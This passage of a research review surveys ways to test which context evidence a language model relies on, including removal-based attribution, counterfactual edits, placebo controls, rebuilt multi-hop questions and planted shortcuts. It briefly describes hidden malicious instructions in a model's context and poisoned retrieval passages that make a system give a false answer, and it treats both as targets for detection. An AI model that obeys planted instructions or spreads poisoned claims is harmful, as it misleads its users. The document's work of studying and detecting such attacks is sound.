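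The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA. With 32 removals, ContextCite generally matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama but poorly for Phi, so good results on one model don't show that attention is reliable for another.

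With only two passages, ContextCite, like Shapley values, can't distinguish the case where either passage is enough from the case where the model needs both. Fitting a line to the results from all four possible contexts gives each passage a weight of ½ in both cases. Logits and the LASSO penalty change the size of the weights, but they are still equal across the two cases. Only the constant b differs, and the attribution scores don't include it.

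### Predicting removal effects from attention

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 times for every response it explains. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do most of that work once, in advance. Their method, AT2, uses the model's attention heads, components that give different weights to earlier words as the model produces each new one. Some heads put most of their weight on text that clearly relates to the answer, and others on text that seems unrelated. AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

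score(i) = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to source i)

The sum covers every head in every layer. To learn the coefficients θ, the researchers took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each context 32 times, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the effects of those removals. This takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. Afterwards, AT2 can score a new response in less than half the time of a single run, because the model has already computed most of what AT2 needs.

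AT2's scores predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that perform many removals for each response. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over the attention heads did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

The researchers also used AT2 to shorten the context for 4,000 HotpotQA questions. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model to answer again. Its F1 rose more than it did when they chose the passages using 32 removals per question or average attention.

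This result shows that AT2 is useful, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. The models also did substantially better when given only the two gold passages. A method that always favoured the gold passages would therefore improve the answers too, even if the model had originally relied on something else.

### Changing the evidence

Deleting a passage shows how the model behaves without that information, while changing a fact in the passage can show whether the model compares that fact with another or only mentions it. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested whether attributions predict how a model responds to such changes.

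One of their HotpotQA questions has the answer "yes" because two films are both documentaries. Two standard attribution methods gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both descriptions, as if the model had compared them. The researchers changed the first "documentary" to "romance", then the second, then both. The model answered "yes" every time, so it wasn't comparing the two words. The scores would have convinced a person, but they were misleading about how the model would behave.

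Ye and colleagues made similar sets of changes for 50 yes-or-no questions. For 50 bridge questions, they added sentences that answer only part of the question. One bridge question asks which government position a woman held, and the added sentence describes Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. The model changed its answer to secretary of state. The researchers then used each attribution of the original example to try to predict whether the model's answer would change.

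| Basis for the prediction | Yes-or-no questions | Bridge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 52% | 56% |
| Model's confidence | 64% | 66% |
| Best scores for single words | 72% | 76% |
| Best scores for pairs of words | 84% | 78% |

The best scores for pairs came from the paper's own method, which measures how words in the question and the context interact. LIME and SHAP, a similar method that bases its fit on Shapley values, both reached 72% on the yes-or-no questions. Both methods delete words from the input. These deletions therefore gave some information about how the model would respond to realistic changes, but not enough to predict its response reliably.

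The accuracies are somewhat too high because Ye and colleagues chose each method's cutoff to get the best result on the same 50 questions. They also found that reordering the paragraphs often changed the answer, an effect that none of the attributions could show.

Changing a fact can also reveal that a model uses a passage it doesn't need. In the earlier example of a made-up name in the bonobo paragraph, a model that repeats the name must have taken it from the text in that run, even if it learned the real name in training. It probably used the paragraph in the original run too, though a model may treat text that contradicts what it learned differently from text that agrees with it.

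Jain and Vedam gave the model the five best passages from a word-overlap search, then compared the effects of removing one, replacing it with another that didn't support the answer, and adding a second copy of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Context | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
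| One passage removed | 28.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0 | 37.0 | 49.0 |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Removing a passage lowered accuracy by almost the same amount as replacing it, so the shorter context can't explain the drop. Qwen-3 8B got 22% of the HotpotQA questions right without any passages, so losing one passage eliminated most of the benefit of having all five.

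These losses are larger than the low BNR of current models on HotpotQA would suggest. The choice of text to remove probably explains part of the difference. Jain and Vedam removed a whole passage, preferably one that the model had named as used and that also had a gold title. Tao and colleagues tested each labelled item in turn and removed only the labelled sentences. Qwen-3 8B is also much smaller than the models in the audit.

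Adding a copy of a passage hardly affected the answers but slightly changed which passages the models named as used. *CUE-R* also reports a "grounding" score for the named passages, but this score counts how many have gold titles, so it is another comparison with human labels.

### Comparing the change with a placebo

A model may become less confident after any edit, whether or not the edit touches evidence. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, controlled for this in tests on video. Their models had to find when an event happens, such as a person fixing a doorknob, and annotators had marked the correct interval. The researchers blacked out the frames inside that interval or, as a placebo, the same number of frames elsewhere in the video. They then compared the log-probability ℓ of the correct answer in each case:

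evidence drop = ℓ(original) − ℓ(event frames blacked out)

placebo drop = ℓ(original) − ℓ(other frames blacked out)

evidence dependence = evidence drop − placebo drop

If the evidence drop is 1.2 and the placebo drop is 1.1, only 0.1 of the evidence drop reflects the model's dependence on the event's frames. Without the placebo, the model would seem to depend on them heavily.

Jin and colleagues examined six versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that they or others had trained to be more accurate. These versions were 9 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model, but their evidence dependence differed from the original's by only −0.09 to +0.05. Two runs of the same training recipe could differ by more than that by chance. Some of the added accuracy came from answering without using the frames. When every frame was black, the original model still gave an interval for 12%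 of the questions, and one trained version did so for 78%.

They also trained a model to have a large evidence drop, with no placebo in the objective. The model learned to react to any edit, and its placebo drop rose far above the original model's. Training instead on the difference between the two drops, with a limit on the placebo drop, raised evidence dependence by 1.63 and accuracy by 4.4 points. A removal score without a placebo is therefore a poor training target, and it can mislead an auditor for the same reason.

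The control condition in Tao and colleagues' audit, which removed background text, is a placebo of this kind. A stricter version would remove a passage on the same topic that doesn't help answer the question. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such passages matter when testing attribution scores. It mixed the evidence first with passages from unrelated queries, then with passages from the same query that didn't contain an answer. Leave-one-out scores distinguished evidence from the other passages almost equally well in both tests, while the accuracy of scores based on similarity to the question fell from nearly perfect to chance. Leave-one-out therefore measured more than whether a passage was on the right topic.

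Researchers can also swap evidence between questions. When Shao (2026) did this with small models in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, their accuracy fell by 63 to 68 points on FEVER and hardly at all on a version of HotpotQA. The HotpotQA result means little, however, because 96% of the examples had the same label.

### Does removal create inputs that the model can't handle?

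A text with missing words may look unlike anything in a model's training data. Critics argue that a drop in accuracy could then come from the strangeness of the input rather than the lost information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that such inputs are a problem but argue that, for a particular trained model, the removal did cause the drop. Their concern is that training never taught the model how to treat such an input, so its response may depend on accidents like the random numbers that set its starting weights, while people who read an attribution expect it to reflect what the model learned.

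Researchers compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models were most accurate when the researchers hid words from the attention mechanism or replaced them with a special mask token. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did, and deleting words lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them did. The measured effect of a removal therefore depends partly on how it is done. ContextCite deletes the text and AT2 hides it from attention, so their scores may differ for this reason alone.

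Hase and colleagues address this by also training models on inputs with most of their words removed. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. With the same search method, comprehensiveness scores fell after this training on every dataset in the main comparison, by up to 24 points out of 100. The original scores may therefore have been partly due to the inputs being unfamiliar. But the training also taught the models to give the correct label from fragments, so they may have come to depend less on any one part of the text.

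This remedy produces a different model, so it can't be used to audit one already in use. But the objection is weaker for whole passages than for single words, because a context with nine paragraphs instead of ten is still ordinary text, and language models regularly receive different numbers of documents. Removing single sentences is riskier because the remaining text may no longer make sense. Without the first sentence of the reserve's paragraph, for example, the next one begins with an "It" that refers to nothing.

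### Redundancy, interactions and the choice of unit

Removing random sets of passages works well when evidence is redundant. If two passages each contain the answer, leave-one-out never removes both, but ContextCite removes both in about a quarter of its random selections, or eight in 32. This works less well as the number of copies grows, because five copies are all missing in only one selection out of 32 on average. It also fails when the other source is the model's memory, which researchers can't remove by changing the context.

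ContextCite and AT2 have more trouble with interactions between sources, because both predict the effect of removing several sources by adding up their separate scores. This worked in the Antarctica example, where the effect of removing two important sentences together was close to the sum of their separate effects. But multi-hop questions are supposed to require a combination of facts, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2's use of attention can't capture interactions between parts of the context.

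For two passages, researchers can measure the interaction directly:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing)

This is −1 if either passage is enough, +1 if the model needs both, and 0 if it answers from memory. It separates the three cases in the earlier table with only four runs of the model per pair. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and the 98 sentences about Antarctica form 4,753. Testing every pair is therefore feasible for the gold passages of a HotpotQA question but not for a long document.

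Removing single sentences rather than whole paragraphs can also change the conclusion. Suppose the bonobo paragraph gave the old name in two sentences. Removing either sentence alone would have no effect, so leave-one-out would score both at 0, but removing the whole paragraph might make the model fail. Scores also depend on how much other text there is. Liu and colleagues estimate that a model's measured reliance on each passage falls by about 0.68% for every 1% increase in the number of passages, so doubling the number would lower the average score by almost 40%. With a fixed cutoff, fewer passages would then count as "influential" in longer contexts, even if the model handled them in the same way.

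The right unit to remove depends on the question. Testing whether a withdrawn study affected an answer requires removing the whole document, along with any copies. Finding the passage behind a claim requires removing smaller units. If removing a document affects the answer but removing any one of its sentences doesn't seem to, the document probably repeats the evidence, so testing both levels is worthwhile.

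### Can removals validate a method based on removals?

Researchers usually evaluate removal-based methods by doing more removals. Leave-one-out always gets the best possible top-k drop score when k = 1, because it picks the source whose removal lowers the probability most. AT2 is trained on the effects of some removals and tested on the effects of others.

This is less circular than it sounds, because a method has to predict the effects of unseen removals and can fail, as average attention did for Phi-3.5-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also define influence as the effect of removal, so their evaluation fits their claim. The circularity matters when someone takes the scores as proof of what the model used. A model can use a passage whose removal changes nothing, and accurate predictions about removals can't reveal that.

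Hase and colleagues developed a search that directly optimizes removal scores. It starts from random selections of words and keeps any change that improves the score. The search beat LIME on sufficiency in every comparison they report in detail, and even picking the best of many random selections beat LIME in nine cases out of ten. On one dataset of medical articles, the words chosen by the search made the model about 21 percentage points more confident than the full text did. Those words were sufficient for the output, but the increase in confidence may show how the model reacts to fragments rather than how it processed the full article.

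Other kinds of test can check attributions independently. With Ye and colleagues' realistic changes, an attribution has to predict the model's behaviour on edited text that still makes sense. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context. When the instructions changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for an overseer looking for a planted page, and the criterion for success didn't come from removals. But it is an easy case, because such an instruction has a large effect and no other text duplicates it. A harder test would use ordinary facts and arrange the task so that the model could get its answer from only one place.

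## Can a test be built in which the evidence used is known in advance?

An attribution method is easier to check when researchers know beforehand what evidence the model must have used. Some have tried writing questions that a model can't answer without every piece of labelled evidence, so that the gold labels also show which evidence the answer depends on. Others have tried planting a cause of the model's output, such as a watermark in an image or a false passage in a database, and checking whether an attribution method finds it.

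### Questions composed from connected steps

*MuSiQue* (2021) is an early attempt to make every hop necessary. It joins single-hop questions from five existing datasets when the answer to one appears in the next. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Crowd workers wrote the final questions, which have two to four hops.

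Joining two questions doesn't guarantee that a reader needs both, so the makers also set two conditions for a trained model M:

M(qᵢ with aⱼ blanked out, C) ≠ aᵢ

M(qᵢ, no passages) ≠ aᵢ

Here qᵢ is one step of the question, aᵢ is its answer, aⱼ is the answer to an earlier step that qᵢ mentions, and C is the context. In the example, the model has to fail on "Who succeeded ___?" even with all the passages, and on "Who was the first President of Namibia?" without any. In practice, the no-passages condition covered only questions that start a chain.

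Shortcuts are more likely to outperform step-by-step reasoning when the chain is longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. If it can answer the last step correctly without the earlier ones with probability r, its success rate doesn't depend on k. With p = 0.9 and four steps, following the whole chain succeeds about 66% of the time, so skipping to the last step works better when r is above about 0.66.

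Only 26.5% of the later steps passed the filter. The distractors are also harder than HotpotQA's, because they are gold evidence for other single-hop questions. A model that never received the question could identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors were ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, but scored 0 with the harder ones. An attribution tool therefore couldn't do well just by picking paragraphs that look related to each other.

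This worked well by the standards of 2021. Disconnected reasoning could account for 37.8 F1 of the answer score on MuSiQue and 68.8 on HotpotQA. A model that reads one paragraph scored 32.0 on the finished dataset, 59.2 on a version built without the filter, and 85.1 on a version with a random split between training and test questions, where it could reuse single-hop facts from training.

However, the conditions hold only for the model used as M, Longformer, a transformer for long texts. When the filter was repeated, models trained on the finished data could still answer 21% of the later steps without the earlier answer. Current models have memorized far more than Longformer had, and their average BNR on MuSiQue is only 27.4%.

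Filtering for difficulty doesn't ensure that a model needs the evidence. Gu and colleagues extended MuSiQue questions to four hops and removed any training question that at least two of four small models answered correctly. But a question can pass such a filter because it is obscure, and a stronger model that happens to know the answer can answer without any of the evidence.

Composition also produces some strange questions. One in MuSiQue asks, "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The gold answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also his father's child, and all nine models that Tao and colleagues tested answered "Mahmoud Mirza". A deletion test would therefore exclude this question.

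### Complete but wrong chains

A model that only picks a plausible answer should do worse when the context contains a second plausible answer with its own chain of support. Bhuiya and colleagues created such chains for HotpotQA. They took questions whose split into two sub-questions had already been checked by people, changed a detail in one sub-question, and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs that answer the altered version.

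One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The correct chain leads to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. The program changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 wrote one paragraph placing the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and another giving that arena 4,500 seats. A model that ignores the word "home" can follow either chain to an answer.

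False paragraphs hurt GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, but its F1 still fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two of them and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, on a total of 250 questions. For some models, the size of the drop depended on whether the false paragraphs were connected. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points when the two formed a chain and 7.0 when they came from unrelated false questions. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more from the unrelated ones.

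Such distractors can make a question less clear, since a reader might reasonably wonder whether some playoff games were also home games. Bhuiya and colleagues had five people answer 49 of the questions using only the relevant sentences. The average person got 70.6% right, and for 95.9% of the questions, at least one person was right. Nobody answered the same questions without the false paragraphs, so it isn't clear how many errors those paragraphs caused.

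A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the remaining correct answers depend on the gold evidence. In Tao and colleagues' audit of these questions, the answer stayed correct after about half of the deletions.

### How REALHOP blocks the other routes

Tao and colleagues combined several of these ideas in REALHOP, a method for rebuilding existing questions. They begin by replacing the people, works and places in the question and its evidence with invented ones, so no model can have learned the resulting facts in training. In their example, Evan Hale's son Liam wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, which Harbor Museum displays.

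They also split some facts across two sentences, neither of which is enough by itself. To convey that Harbor Museum displays the manuscript, one sentence may list *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another, elsewhere in the text, may give Harbor Museum as the venue for that entry.

For each hop, the test also includes complete paths to wrong answers. For example, Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays, so a model can no longer answer by naming the only museum in the text and has to distinguish the son from the nephew. In a "strict" path, the mismatch with the question must come at the hop under test. A "flexible" path may also go wrong at a later hop.

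Language models write the new sentences and insert them into the original passages, and the program records where each fact appears. Automated and semantic checks then remove questions with missing facts, ambiguous names or unintended correct answers. Tao and colleagues fixed the final set of questions before running any deletion tests, so they didn't select questions for a high BNR.

On 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. With the full context, the three models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, compared with 86.1% to 88.7% of the originals. BNR covers only correctly answered questions, so the lower accuracy could have changed which questions counted. But the increase was about the same, 67 to 70 points, on questions that each model answered correctly in both versions.

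The models were also more sensitive to deletions in general on the rebuilt questions. Removing background text made 7% to 10% of their correct answers wrong, compared with 2% to 3% on the original questions. Subtracting these placebo failures from the failures after evidence was removed gives an evidence-specific effect of 84 to 87 percentage points, up from 21 to 23 on the originals. So this general sensitivity explains only a small part of the high BNR.

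Most of the models' mistakes followed the added paths. With the full context, 64% to 70% of their wrong answers exactly matched a wrong ending that Tao and colleagues had planned.

### Which route mattered most?

Tao and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on 73 questions, after removing seven with faulty wording or answers. The table gives percentages averaged over the three current models.

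| Version of the questions | Accuracy | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Gold evidence rewritten, no wrong paths | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Rewritten, with flexible wrong paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Rewritten, with strict wrong paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Rewritten, with both | 82.8 | 91.3 |

With the original questions, an average of 76.7% of deletions left the answer correct. Rewriting the evidence reduced this to 42.1%, and then adding both kinds of wrong path reduced it to 8.7%. Each change lowered the average by about 34 points.

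After rewriting, the models can't answer from memory because the facts are invented. They also can't rely on the unlabelled text that supported the original answer, because it doesn't mention the new names. The experiment can't separate these two effects from each other or from the effect of splitting facts.

Surface cues probably explain most of the 42.1% that remained after rewriting. If *Winter Letters* is the only manuscript on display in the text, a model can name Harbor Museum without knowing who Liam's father was. The wrong paths remove this cue, and the sharp fall in remaining answers suggests that current models often use such cues when they have no other way to answer.

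The split depends on the order of the changes, because Tao and colleagues didn't add wrong paths to the original questions. A model that could both remember an answer and guess it from a cue would keep giving that answer until it could do neither, so the whole difference would count as an effect of the second change. Leave-one-out has the same problem with duplicated passages.

The wrong paths also change what happens after a deletion. If the sentence about the son is deleted, the text may still contain everything needed to reach West Museum through the nephew. The model then has a well-supported wrong answer, whereas without the nephew it might have guessed correctly. The model does depend on the deleted sentence in this document, but it might not need the same sentence in a document without a nephew.

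### What the invented names cost

Real questions are usually about things a model partly knows. A doctor's AI assistant combines its training with the patient's notes, and a model answering the bonobo question may combine memory with the text. REALHOP is designed to remove that mixture by asking about invented people, so a BNR of 94% on it doesn't show how much a model would depend on a company's real documents. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover the full range of natural needs.

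The text is also less natural. A passage about a real subject may suddenly mention a fictional man's manuscript, and few writers would use a catalogue entry number to identify a museum. Two annotators checked 100 of the 790 rebuilt questions, and a third settled their disagreements. Of these, 98 passed, and the other two contained a pronoun that referred to the wrong person. The annotators saw the correct answers and judged whether the evidence and wrong paths were sound. They didn't try to answer the questions themselves, so there is no human score for comparison.

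The protection against memory won't last if later models train on the published questions, although researchers can run the method again with new names.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, kept their text more consistent by replacing each real name with the same invented one throughout the dataset. They gave models five documents and asked them to judge whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. To check that memory couldn't help, they also tested the models without documents. Accuracy was 24% to 36%, around the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

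That result mainly shows that models can't classify documents they aren't given. A better check for memory would give a model the altered question alone and record whether it ever produces the original answer. A model that linked the altered question to the original could still use memorised information about the original to work out which replacement fits.

Tao and colleagues used REALHOP to compare models, but it could also be used to grade attribution methods. As with any questions that pass a deletion test, the labels would be good for finding evidence a method missed but poor for penalising extra highlights, since a model may compare the son's manuscript with the nephew's before choosing.

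### Planting a shortcut in a classifier

Researchers can test attribution without relying on human labels by planting a cause for the model's predictions. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with models that classify short texts, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. They copied some of the reviews, inserted made-up words into the copies and set each copy's label by a rule about those words. The copies made the dataset 20% larger.

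The label followed one of three rules. In the simplest, a single made-up word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if a certain other word is also present. In the third, the order of two words determines the label, so a review is negative if they appear in one order and positive in the other. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of words. For example, models trained on film reviews learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the number means little without the words around it.

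Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rule. They made a test set in which every review contained the made-up words and the rule alone set the label. Models trained on the altered data labeled at least 99.7% of the reviews correctly, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels, so the models trained on the altered data must have used the made-up words.

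An attribution method ranks all the words in a review, and its precision is the share of its top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. For a two-word rule, the researchers count the top two words. The table shows precision on IMDB film reviews for two models, BERT and an older recurrent network called an LSTM. The results for integrated gradients and LIME use settings that worked fairly well.

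| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes as the numbers representing a word change. The simplest method scores a word by the length of its gradient. Another multiplies the gradient by the word's numbers. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

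No method was best for both models. Gradient length found nearly all the planted words in BERT. In the LSTM, it was perfect on single words but found only about half of each ordered pair. Small choices also mattered, since averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision on single words from 0.99 to about 0.4. A good result on one model and one simple shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable elsewhere.

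The checks are less convincing for pairs than for single words. In the ordered-pair test set, both words are always present, so a model could get every label right by reacting only to whichever comes first. An attribution that highlighted only that word would be correct but get a precision of 0.5. The researchers made this less likely by adding single made-up words to some ordinary training reviews without changing their labels, so that one word alone did not reliably predict the label. Deleting one word from each pair and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the model uses both.

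### Making the planted cause unavoidable

A planted cause can serve as ground truth only if the model can't ignore it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an image dataset so that they would know how important different features were to each model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a model classifying backgrounds can rely entirely on the background, even if an added object also predicts the label. They also retrained a model on another planted dataset, of dogs and birds in matching surroundings. It did well with either the animal or the background alone, so they couldn't know which one a correct attribution should highlight.

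Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the original labels unreliable. They keep each example's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then alter the input according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image labelled positive. A model that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a model with accuracy well above 50% must be using the watermark. If r is 0.8, the model needs the watermark only to exceed 80% accuracy.

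They trained 100 models to distinguish similar bird species, each with r set to 0.5 and one of five alterations, such as blurring, a brightness change or a watermark. About 70 of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct attribution for these models should put nearly all its weight on the altered area, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its weight on the altered areas, which covered an average of 40% of the image.

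In a similar test on beer reviews, the researchers assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier reached 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the classifier's attention. Their average share of attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%. This network passes information between neighbouring words before attention is applied, so its attention to another word could have picked up information about an article nearby, but a person reading the highlights would still have missed the articles.

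Systems that select words and classify from those words alone did much better on these reviews, and nearly always selected articles. But when only half of each review had informative articles, some versions also selected articles from the other half. The classifier had no reason to use those articles, so the selections included words that didn't matter.

A model can also rely on the absence of a feature. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, a model can classify an image as negative because that corner is empty, and the correct attribution is then the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct any attribution within the area where a watermark could have appeared. The attribution methods usually did better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing.

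The same problem arises with text. A model that answers the bonobo question by finding the only animal mentioned depends on the bonobo paragraph and on the absence of other animals from the other nine paragraphs. Highlighting sentences can't show that the model depends on this absence, but adding a paragraph about a second animal would.

### Planting a passage

Training a special model takes time, and the trained model may behave differently from the one an overseer wants to check. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, researchers can instead plant a passage in the database without changing the model.

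*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses security attacks of this kind. In its example, an attacker adds passages that make a system name Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI. A user reports the error, and the aim is to find the passages responsible among possibly millions. The researchers know which passages the attacker added, so they can grade the result exactly. This test suits an overseer looking for a bad source much better than gold labels do.

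The RAGOrigin method gives the model passages in batches, starting with those most similar to the question, until enough batches no longer produce the false answer. It then scores each of these passages on its similarity to the question according to the search system, how closely its meaning matches the question's, and how strongly it pushes the model toward the wrong answer. It averages the three scores and separates the high-scoring passages from the rest. RAGOrigin outperformed existing methods in tests with 15 kinds of attack on seven datasets, one of which had 16.7 million texts.

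Only the last of the three scores measures influence on the model. The other two work because attackers must write passages that the search system will retrieve, so planted passages tend to resemble the question unusually closely. This resemblance is a sensible clue for catching attackers, but it also means a method can succeed here partly by recognising what planted passages look like, as word overlap does with HotpotQA's gold paragraphs.

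The labels in such a test also mark every passage the attacker added, whether or not the model used it. Suppose an attacker plants five passages naming Tim Cook and the model takes the name from one. All five are labeled correct, so a method that identified only the passage the model used would be scored as missing four. Leave-one-out might give all five a score of 0 because they duplicate each other. Counting all five is right when the goal is to clean a database, but researchers testing whether a method can identify the evidence behind an answer should plant one passage at a time.

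Error reports are also hard to interpret because a model can give a false answer without being attacked. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to errors caused by planted passages. An overseer who doesn't know what caused an error would first have to establish that the answer came from the database.

### Confirming that the model used the plant

A model might give an answer that matches a planted passage's false claim without using the passage, either because it would have given that answer anyway or because another document contains the same claim. The simplest check, like Khan and Bhuyan's control, is to remove the passage and run the model again. If the false answer disappears, it depended on the planted passage.

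Changing the planted fact is a stronger check. For example, if researchers replace the made-up name in the bonobo paragraph with another and the model's answer changes to match, the model is taking the name from the paragraph.

Huq and colleagues' contradictory contexts could be used to build such a test. Each context contains two copies of the gold document that differ in the answer, and both answers are invented. If a model gives one of these answers, researchers know which copy it came from and can check whether an attribution method points to that copy or the other. The copies are almost identical in style and in similarity to the question, so a method that relies on those features would do no better than chance. Huq and colleagues used the pairs only to test whether models detect a contradiction. A model that reports the contradiction has used both copies, so the attribution test would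 have to exclude such answers.

These checks identify where the answer came from, but not every passage that affected it. In a two-hop question, the model may have used one passage to decide whose name to look for, then taken the invented name from another. To test for that, researchers would change the first passage to point to a different person and check whether the answer changes to match. REALHOP's wrong paths make this change possible because the text already contains a full set of facts about that person.

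### Do results on planted causes carry over?

*AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution methods in fully synthetic settings. It presents these settings as a controlled laboratory for examining a method before anyone deploys it, while conceding that they may look primitive compared with real data. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend a "dry run", in which developers try their chosen method on models guaranteed to use a known feature before applying it to the real model.

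This is a good argument for using planted evidence to reject methods. If a method can't find the one word that determines every label, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler cause. A failure could still be specific to the planted case. LIME, for example, was usually less precise on BERT when it replaced words with a mask token than with an "unknown" token, possibly because only the "unknown" token appeared in BERT's final training. But a developer who wants to defend a method after such a failure should have to show that the planted case caused it.

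Success on such a test is harder to interpret, because natural evidence can be more complex than a planted word. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, methods that were perfect on single words often failed on pairs, and most did worse on longer texts. Natural evidence may also run over several passages, appear twice, or matter only a little. Zhou and colleagues tested partial causes by making the original labels more reliable, so that a model could use both the bird and the alteration. With r at 0.8, the alteration should receive at least 70% of the credit under the rules that define Shapley values. SHAP, which is meant to approximate those values, followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

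Tests with planted facts are most informative when they resemble the intended use. To check a method for a company's document assistant, researchers could use the assistant's own model and documents of ordinary length. They could write the planted facts in the documents' usual style, and include some that appear twice and some that matter only in combination. The results would apply only to that model and that kind of document.

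To be sure that the text is the only source of an answer, researchers have to plant information that the model couldn't have learned in training. Such tests therefore can't cover the common case in which the answer is both in the text and learned in training. An attribution method could pass every planted test and still be wrong about an answer like "pygmy chimpanzee", which is in the bonobo paragraph and which the model probably also learned in training. Changing the name in the paragraph doesn't solve this, because the text then no longer matches what the model learned.

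## Can looking inside the model settle which evidence it used?

Deleting or changing the bonobo paragraph can't always show whether a model copied "pygmy chimpanzee" from the text or recalled it from training. But copying and recall should involve different computations, so researchers with access to the model's internal states can try to tell them apart.

### Copying a state from one run into another

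A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has an internal state for each token, which is a list of numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens, while components called MLPs process the information at each token separately. Activation patching tests what a state or component contributes. Researchers run the model on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copy one internal state from the first run into the second, and measure how much the second output changes.

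Van Dort and Heuss used this technique to study how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to cite a document. They ran each question twice. One run included a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" for a question about Uganda's capital. The other included an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. The instructions told the model to cite a relevant document, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the answer, the model could open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers took the model's raw score for the bracket, subtracted its raw score for the full stop, and compared this difference across runs:

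score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one state from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means that copying the state restored half of the preference for citing.

Copying a state from the relevant run into the irrelevant one tests whether that state is enough to restore the citation. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the model needs the original state to cite.

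### How a small model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss found that many attention heads and MLPs contribute to the decision to cite, and that no single component controls it. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The decision seems to require several conditions to hold at once.

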